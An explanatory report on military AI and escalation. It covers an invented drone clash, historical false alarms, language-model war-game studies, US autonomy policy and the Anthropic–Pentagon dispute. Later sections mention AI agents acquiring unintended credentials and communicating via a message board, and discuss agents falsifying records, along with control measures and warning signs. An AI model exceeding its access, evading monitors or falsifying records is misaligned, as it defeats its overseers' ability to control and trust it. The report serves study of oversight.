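|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The wind | Pushes one of East's patrol drones across the river |
| 0:05 | West's software | Jams the drone's radio link |
| 0:20 | West's air defence | Shoots the drone down, because it has kept coming |
| 0:25 | East's software | Sends three armed drones, already in the air, to look for it |
| 0:40 | West's duty officer | Opens the first alert |
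| 1:30 | West's radar | Locks on to the armed drones |
| 1:33 | East's drones | Fire at the radar, killing four of its crew at 1:50 |
| 1:55 | West's software | Fires rockets at the station controlling the drones, killing 11 people at 2:40 |
| 4:00 | Both duty officers | Reach their commanders |
| 30:00 | Both governments | Hear that the other side has attacked |

Fifteen people are dead more than a minute before either commander hears about the drone. West's records show that an intruder ignored the border and armed drones then killed a radar crew. East's records show that West destroyed a harmless drone, threatened the search party and then killed 11 people. Both sets of records are accurate, but they omit the wind's role.

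A person could have stopped the escalation at several points. If West's rockets had needed an officer's approval, for example, the officer might have withheld it and the clash might have ended with four deaths. The scenario depends on both states having authorized machines to fire across a border in peacetime, which is a much bigger step than using software to find targets.

Fifteen deaths also don't have to lead to war. In June 2020, 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died in a fight on their countries' disputed border, and the two governments avoided a war. In the invented clash, the ministers would still have to choose what to do next, but they would face dead soldiers, an angry public and a misleading account of who started it. If the machines kept firing while the ministers talked, the ministers might never be able to decide fast enough to keep up with the fighting.

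### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery's software classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The aircraft's friend-or-foe identification equipment gave no usable reply, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men on board. On 2 April, another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

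The Tornado case shows that a human in the loop may add little protection. The crew could have held fire, but they had a minute to decide, their screen showed a missile, and no other source contradicted it. If they had waited and the missile had been real, they might have died.

Another incident that week more closely resembles the border clash. On 24 March, instruments in a US F-16 warned its pilot that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. The pilot and the battery were on the same side, but each treated the other as a threat, much as West's radar and East's drones did. Unlike West and East, they had the same commanders, who could resolve the confusion.

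None of these incidents led to escalation, because a mistaken attack on one's own side doesn't give an enemy a reason to retaliate. They also can't be used to calculate a reliable error rate. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions in that campaign, and armies without automation have killed many of their own soldiers. The incidents do show that a system can make mistakes that its operators have no time to discover.

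### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

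This story shows that a warning system can report an attack that isn't happening, and that a person may spot the error by using knowledge the system doesn't have. In Petrov's case, that knowledge was that five missiles would be an odd way to start a nuclear war. People often go further and tell the story as proof that a human in the loop saved the world.

But Petrov had no authority to launch. His job was to report, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had their own doubts and other evidence. Nobody can know whether they would have ordered a launch. One officer's good judgement also doesn't show how often others would do the same, and the Patriot crew believed what their screen showed.

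Petrov had a little more time than the Patriot crew, and he had a reason to doubt the warning that was independent of the system that issued it. An officer with neither may do no better than the machine. If armies use AI to merge satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one assessment, they should be careful not to remove the separate evidence that lets someone like Petrov disagree.

### War games with language models in 2024

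Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises because these models, unlike the software in the Patriot batteries or the Soviet warning system, can advise a government on what to do next.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional country for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. They ran ten games for each of five models in each of three starting situations: neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. They didn't tell the models that the games were simulations.

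They scored each action by its severity:

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

The average score rose during the games for every model in every situation, although most rises were too small to be statistically significant. In some games, the score also jumped by more than 50% in a single turn, and Rivera and colleagues could not easily predict these jumps.

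In the neutral situation, 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, which came to about 1.2 nuclear actions per game with eight countries acting for 14 turns. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none in any situation. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions took about 20 per game, and once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

This suggests that safety training made a large difference. It also means the most alarming results come from a model that companies would not normally offer to customers. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn against using it to judge how such systems would act in general.

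*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a war game. Working in 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised a US president during a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. Between the game's two moves, the president used a new AI-enabled weapon that misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, an accident similar to the border clash.

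GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but less likely to stay restrained after the accident.

| Players | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
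| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The experts' own figures are high, so escalation in a war game isn't peculiar to machines. The models resembled people less in their arguments than in their choices. When Lamparth and colleagues asked a model to simulate a team's discussion, the simulated players rarely disagreed. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices.

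All these models are now old. The two studies are better evidence of what researchers should look for than of how current models behave.

### Nuclear signals, nuclear use and all-out war

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games over 329 turns, each leading one of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced its intended move and chose its actual one, which could be different. Its options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

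Press accounts often blur the results by treating every nuclear action as the same thing. The levels were very different:

| Level reached | How often |
|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations | All 21 games |
| The level of tactical nuclear use, or higher | 20 games (95%) |
| The level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike, or higher | 16 games (76%) |
| All-out nuclear war | Reached three times, and deliberately chosen once |

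Tactical use means limited use of nuclear weapons, for instance against troops on a battlefield. The 95% figure counts every action at that level or above, and some of the higher levels are threats. A model that jumped straight to threatening a strategic strike would count towards the figure without having used a weapon.

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one of the three cases. The other two resulted from a rule that Payne added to simulate accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was accidental. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded but limited nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war.

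Those two cases are the nearest these experiments came to a war that no one chose. GPT-5.2's own actions had brought it so close to such a war that one accident could start it. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of going wrong, a side that takes ten of them has about a 65% chance of at least one accident, however carefully it picks each action.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In games without one, it reached the level of tactical use 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of them. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios. But a buyer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

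No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats usually failed, with the opponent de-escalating after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

The outcome also depended on which models played each other. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. In one alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. If two states relied on AI advisers, the danger could depend on the pairing of models, which neither state would control.

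The rules of the game probably account for some of the escalation. A state gained territory by acting more aggressively than its opponent, and it won if it gained enough. All-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, so the players had much less to lose than real leaders would.

### A benchmark and a change of language

Two studies from August 2026 tested single decisions instead of whole games, which makes it easier to change one thing at a time.

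For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences to some versions. They gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, and Claude never did. These shares aren't directly comparable with Payne's much higher figure of 95%, because they count single answers, while Payne's counts long games in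 which either side crossed a nuclear threshold at least once.

The least reassuring result is that the models often changed their answers when only the order of the options changed. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would have no way of knowing that the next answer might be completely different. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

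The average share of nuclear options also depended on which country the models advised. It was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a prompt affects whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last turn of a game against a country that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. Each model received each version of the prompt 30 times.

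The table gives the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch.

| Situation | Prompt in English | Prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly, so only a launch could win | 97% | 90% |
| Evenly matched | 93% | 17% |
| Already winning, so a launch was unnecessary | 40% | 0% |

When it was already winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched 13% of the time in Japanese, compared with 53% in English. But it launched every time in French and Portuguese, so switching from English to another language can make a model either more or less aggressive. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

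To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English, again with Claude already winning, and told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Without any instruction about how to reason, it had launched in 40% of runs, so telling it to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate, even though the instruction had nothing to do with strategy.

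Claude's reasoning in Japanese more often mentioned moral costs and civilian deaths. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the bombings of 1945, may have influenced the model. That is plausible but hard to test without access to the training data. A Claude model also translated the prompts, which could have contributed. But translation can't explain the results in cases where only the language of the reasoning changed.

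### Would a model give the same advice in a real crisis?

A model that launches a nuclear strike in a board game might not recommend one to a president, just as people who conquer Europe in a game of Risk don't usually want to do it in real life. Touchent used a game partly because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. The experiment therefore left out a safeguard that a real user would meet. But armed forces might get versions that refuse less often, since a planning tool that won't discuss attacks is of little use to them.

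The experiments also rarely include a human for comparison. Only Lamparth and colleagues had experts play the same game, and the experts often escalated too. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers, so their benchmark can't show whether 8% or 23% is too high a rate of nuclear threats. Experienced officials might also threaten nuclear use in some of the scenarios.

I think the findings about instability are more likely to carry over to real crises than the launch rates, which depend on the rules of the game. If a model's answer changes with the language, the deadline or simply a second run, there is no obvious reason why it would become steadier in a crisis, when officials would be writing hurried prompts about events nobody had anticipated.

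Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model would more likely influence such a decision than make it. Suppose a crisis team asks an AI adviser 20 questions, and each answer has an independent 8% chance, the lowest rate in the benchmark, of recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The chance of at least one such recommendation is 81%. A sensible team might discard it, but a tired official who already favours a threat could pick it out and present it as the machine's neutral advice.

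A better experiment would give human teams the same crisis and randomly assign some of them an AI adviser. Researchers could then see whether the adviser changes what people do, which matters more than what it would do alone. They should include deadlines and ask every important question more than once.

### Could AI slow escalation down?

The same technology could give leaders more time and better information. In the border clash, software that compared the drone's path with the wind could have shown West's duty officer within seconds that the drone had probably drifted. In 1983, a system better at distinguishing sunlight from rocket exhaust might not have raised an alarm. Continuous AI monitoring of an enemy's bases could also reassure a nervous government that no attack was coming.

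For nuclear early warning, the benefit depends on what people do with a better system. Roughly,

mistaken launches per year = false alarms per year × chance that leaders act on a false alarm

Suppose a country has one serious false alarm a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching in response. AI then cuts false alarms to one every ten years. If leaders stay equally sceptical of the alarms, the risk falls tenfold. But if they come to trust the system so much that they would act on one false alarm in 50, the risk doubles.

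They would be wrong to trust it that much, because real attacks are so rare that even an excellent system will mostly give false alarms. If the chance of a real attack were 1 in 1,000 a year and the improved system never missed one, about 99% of its alarms would still be false. Engineers would also have to rely on simulations and missile tests, because there is no data from a real nuclear war.

Better surveillance can reassure one government while alarming its rival. If AI can find an enemy's mobile missile launchers in satellite images, the enemy may fear losing them in a surprise attack and plan to fire them sooner.

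AI might be most useful before a crisis. Lamparth and colleagues note that language models could make war games much cheaper, so states could test many more scenarios and look for ways to avoid unintended escalation. The models are poor substitutes for human players, but they don't have to imitate a commander convincingly to find a loop in which two sets of automatic rules trigger each other. West could run its border software against thousands of guesses at East's and discover that a lost drone sometimes leads to rocket fire. It could then require an officer's approval for the rockets, or add a delay.

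A long-range nuclear missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and leaders have only part of that time to decide how to respond. If AI confirmed or dismissed a warning four minutes sooner, leaders could use those minutes to check it against other evidence or call the other side. But they would gain no extra time if the military had rewritten its procedures to launch four minutes earlier.

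## What keeps humans in control of military AI, and how well does it hold?

Whether faster warnings give leaders more time to think depends on the rules they work under. Governments and companies have made several rules and promises that could help keep people in charge of military AI. The table lists the main ones as of late November 2026.

| Rule or promise | Whom it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
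| US directive 3000.09 | The US Department of Defense | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| US–China statement of 2024 | Nobody in law | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN talks in Geneva | Nobody yet | Autonomous weapons |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody in law, though six companies signed it | The companies' own frontier models |
| US–China AI dialogue of September 2026 | Nobody in law | AI incidents, with no announced limits on weapons |

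Of these, only the directive imposes duties on the people who build and use weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

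The directive also requires that a weapon work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

In the United States, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before full development, and three must approve them again before forces use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. If the army at the bridge were American and wanted to let its convoy drones choose their own targets, the reviewers would have to check how the drones limit the risk to people who aren't targets, how engineers tested them, and whether lawyers had found them legal.

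Some weapons are not subject to these reviews. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. This is reasonable, because nobody can approve each interceptor when dozens of missiles arrive at once. But the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were doing a similar job. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for "urgent military need", which commanders are most likely to claim during a war.

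Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, are exempt too. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case that is hard to classify. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected or selecting targets themselves. The directive excludes a whole model of tank from counting as a specific group, but it doesn't specify how far a group can scatter before it stops being one.

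Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also depend on how people use it. Anduril, an American weapons company, sells a drone called the Altius that can carry out an entire mission alone. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each attack. An army could presumably turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon without changing its appearance.

The phrase "appropriate levels" is vague on purpose. According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. A drone searching a town needs different rules from a gun that shoots down missiles at sea. But if an officer approves a target every few seconds and calls this appropriate, the directive contains no number that would prove the officer wrong.

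### Software that isn't a weapon

The largest gap may be that the directive covers weapons but not most of the software that supports them. Maven and the planning agents in Agent Network seem to fall outside it because they are not weapons, even though they could influence many more attacks than any one drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. This would extend the reviews to software that poses much of the danger, but reviewers would have far more to examine.

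Directive 3000.09 also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it doesn't require anyone to review a military hacking agent, even though such an agent could be one of the hardest systems to recall. Other rules may cover these agents, but the public can't easily check because armed forces keep most of their hacking tools secret.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September. On 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version, and no newer text appears to be public.

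The Pentagon's targeting doctrine suggests where policy may be heading. The version officials approved in April envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine and the official's statement could both be true, since the chapter in question is about the future.

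Some senators want to put human control into law so that the Pentagon could not remove it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. Committee approval did not make the provision law, and in October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong protections in the bill.

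### Do officials follow the guidelines?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. It asked about six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results, which the GAO published on 14 October:

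- Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their project in real operations.
- Four said that their project's requirements did not match the principles.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least the first steps to follow the principles, which are guidance, not orders. The survey therefore doesn't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. But the directive requires monitoring, which takes people, for the autonomous weapons that go through senior review.

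The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*), which left more than 100 projects for each member of staff. The GAO found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other posts.

Civilian protection has suffered similarly. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general reported in May that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and funding for its data platform, and that its senior committee had stopped meeting. Without that data, the Pentagon will find it harder to tell whether AI contributes to attacks on the wrong people.

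### Promises about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said this jointly. The statement is a political promise with no inspections or penalties, and Biden left office two months later.

Leaders give up little by keeping the promise, since few would want a machine to make this decision for them. Soviet leaders had rejected a fully automatic Perimeter even though no treaty required them to. The statement could still help an official argue against a proposal to automate a launch, and later talks could build on it.

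The main weakness of the promise to leave the decision to a human is that it doesn't cover the information behind that decision. Suppose an AI system merges satellite and radar data and reports to a president that 200 missiles are on their way. The president has ten minutes to decide and no other source of information. The president would still make the decision, as promised, but the system's report would largely determine it.

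In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to keep humans involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise comes closer to addressing the problem, but each government can decide for itself which actions are critical. None of these states lets a rival inspect its warning software, so outsiders have to trust that they are keeping the promise.

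### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the ordinary laws of war apply to them. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. For more than a decade, states have discussed adding specific rules under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

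At a review conference in November 2026, the treaty's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

The conference therefore agreed to write a text without agreeing on its legal force. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

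Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and to restrict the rest. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, so they have a starting point. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and now the drafting alone may last until late 2028.

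States that want binding rules could negotiate somewhere else. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution that, according to the Red Cross, called for negotiations. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines went outside the consensus process and got a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave much of the danger unaddressed, though it might still make such weapons less acceptable and harder to sell.

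Even a binding treaty might not cover most military AI, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets. Software that proposed 1,000 targets an hour could fall outside the treaty if people approved each one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies an AI model can also try to limit how armed forces use it. Anthropic tried this with Claude, and the resulting dispute reached two federal courts. The table lists the events in order, based mainly on National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

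| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before the dispute | Anthropic holds a $200 million Pentagon contract and is the first frontier AI company with models on classified government networks |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon demands "all lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refuses two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons |
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce that they will remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain |
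| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then orders its own offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and bars contractors from using them in Pentagon work |
| 27 August | A federal court in California sets aside a designation under one law |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the designation under another law, by two votes to one |

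Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that frontier models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth held that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). His position reflects a reasonable worry that a supplier could decide which missions an elected government may carry out, or that a tool could refuse to work in the middle of a battle.

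The two courts reached different results partly because the laws differ. The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge, Rita Lin, held that a company openly enforcing its terms did not meet that definition. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law didn't require a bad motive. It also found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations.

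Judge Karen Henderson dissented because, in her view, a supplier that is open about its limits and enforces them honestly does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon's worry about reliability would justify buying a different model, but it is a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, because Anthropic had announced its limits in advance and the military didn't have to discover them in battle. Still, the ruling stands unless a higher court overturns it, and other AI companies now know that they can lose more than one contract by building limits into a model.

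Anthropic's limits would also have left many of the dangers in place, because they prohibited fully autonomous weapons but not software that helps people approve attacks very quickly. US forces used Claude in the campaign against Iran, which began the day after Trump and Hegseth announced Claude's removal.

Beyond this one dispute, Trump's June memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that changes its mind and from a hacker who takes over the supplier's controls, but it also prevents the supplier from switching off a misbehaving model. Government staff would have to do that instead, since the memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor and correct it.

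### The September accord and the US–China dialogue

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's security incidents, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
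2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board.

The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could therefore choose a lenient evaluator and still keep its promise.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes no passages that mention military use, and the Pentagon promised nothing. The accord could still help indirectly. If an auditor found that a model falsified its records, the Pentagon would benefit from knowing before it used that model to plan attacks. But a civilian auditor may never see how a model behaves on a classified network, where it has different instructions and permissions.

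On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

A few days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Neither country appears to have accepted any limit on military AI in the agreement. The channel could still help in a military crisis. In the invented border clash, a quick call about the drifting drone might have kept the ministers from escalating. But the officials answering would need to know what their own army's software was doing, and military secrecy might prevent this.

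### Limiting what a system can reach and do

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research argue that people should limit where they deploy an AI system, what it can access and what it may do. These limits are available now, even though no reliable method of alignment is. They also work against a pure malfunction, since a faulty system with no access to weapons can't fire them.

Applied to the supply agent at the bridge, such limits might look like this:

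| The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|
| Read fuel and ammunition levels | Change the records that people use to check its work |
| Draft a delivery plan | Send trucks without an officer's approval |
| Ask for more access | Give itself more access |
| Exchange data with the depots | Reach the convoy's armed drones |

Written limits on what an agent can access are not enough. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found credentials that gave them access nobody had meant them to have. The army would need to test what the agent could actually reach, ideally by having a skilled team try to break the limits.

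Military pressure also works against such limits. An officer who must approve every truck slows the convoys, and after a month without mistakes the approval may seem pointless. The army might then stop requiring it for small deliveries, and later for all deliveries. One precaution would be to require a fresh review for each new permission, as the directive does when engineers substantially change a weapon's algorithms or its targets.

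Stix and colleagues don't think these limits will always be enough. They expect society eventually to reach a state of vulnerability, in which one fault or misaligned system could cause a catastrophe. People would then have to prevent such a trigger indefinitely, through threat modelling, rules on deployment, emergency plans, testing, monitoring and technical controls. If safeguards have a chance q of failing in any year, and the years are independent, the chance that they hold for T years is

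P = (1 − q)ᵀ

Safeguards with a 1% chance of failing each year would have only a 61% chance of lasting 50 years. Cutting the yearly chance of failure to 0.1% would raise that to 95%. Keeping AI systems away from the most dangerous equipment is therefore better than relying on never making a mistake.

### Warning signs and emergency plans

The summer's incidents rank at Level 2 on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, which is meant to alert people before control becomes hard to regain. But a warning only helps if people act on it, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after they saw agents using a message board.

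An army could reduce this problem by deciding in advance what each warning should trigger. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from the Institute's scale.

| Danger | Warning sign | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| An AI works against its operators | The agent's fuel log disagrees with a count by hand | Suspend its permissions and keep all its records |
| People hand over decisions | Staff fail an exercise in planning a convoy without software | Plan one day's deliveries a week by hand |
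| Automated forces escalate a conflict | A simulation shows two sides' rules triggering each other | Require an officer's approval for the weapon that widens the conflict |

Public incident scales work less well for military systems because armed forces classify many of their failures. Analysts could count the incidents at AI companies and miss a worse one at a military headquarters. Governments could keep a classified version, but then the people reading the warnings would work for the organisation that wants to keep using the software.

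Warnings also need an emergency plan with a clear threshold for action, which Somani and colleagues at RAND found missing. An army's plan would also have to establish who can order a shutdown, which forces keep working without the software, and who calls neighbouring countries before they notice drones behaving strangely. Directive 3000.09 requires procedures for switching off each weapon's functions, but it doesn't address how an army would defend itself if it had to withdraw the same software from every unit at once.

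The best test of human control would be to switch off the AI software during a large exercise. If the headquarters can still carry out its mission, such as holding a bridge, its commander can risk shutting the software down on an early, uncertain warning that something is wrong with it. An army that has never tried this may wait for overwhelming evidence, particularly if an enemy is about to attack.

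### Could rivals check each other?

A state may accept limits more readily if it can check that its rivals accept them too. Under New START, a nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but they would find it much harder to tell by looking at a drone whether it can choose a target without permission.

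Suppose a treaty bans software that does this, and 50 of an army's 1,000 drones contain it. Inspectors who examine 60 drones at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50, if they can recognise the software. But the army could remove the software before the inspection and reinstall it afterwards. It might also refuse to show inspectors the code, since an enemy could use it to find weaknesses.

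Limits on the largest AI systems would be easier to check, because states could monitor the large data centres and the few chip factories those systems depend on. Such monitoring would not help with a drone whose computer costs a few hundred dollars.

States could also keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each attack and what that person saw. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told members of Congress in September that an AI system's autonomy matters, but so does whether people can audit its decisions afterwards. Few governments would show such records to an enemy during a war, but they might let a neutral body examine one incident, as both sides in the border clash would have had reason to do. The records should come from separate equipment, because they would be useless if the AI system could falsify them.

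### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a different way to restrain states. If one state tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because every state would expect this, none would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

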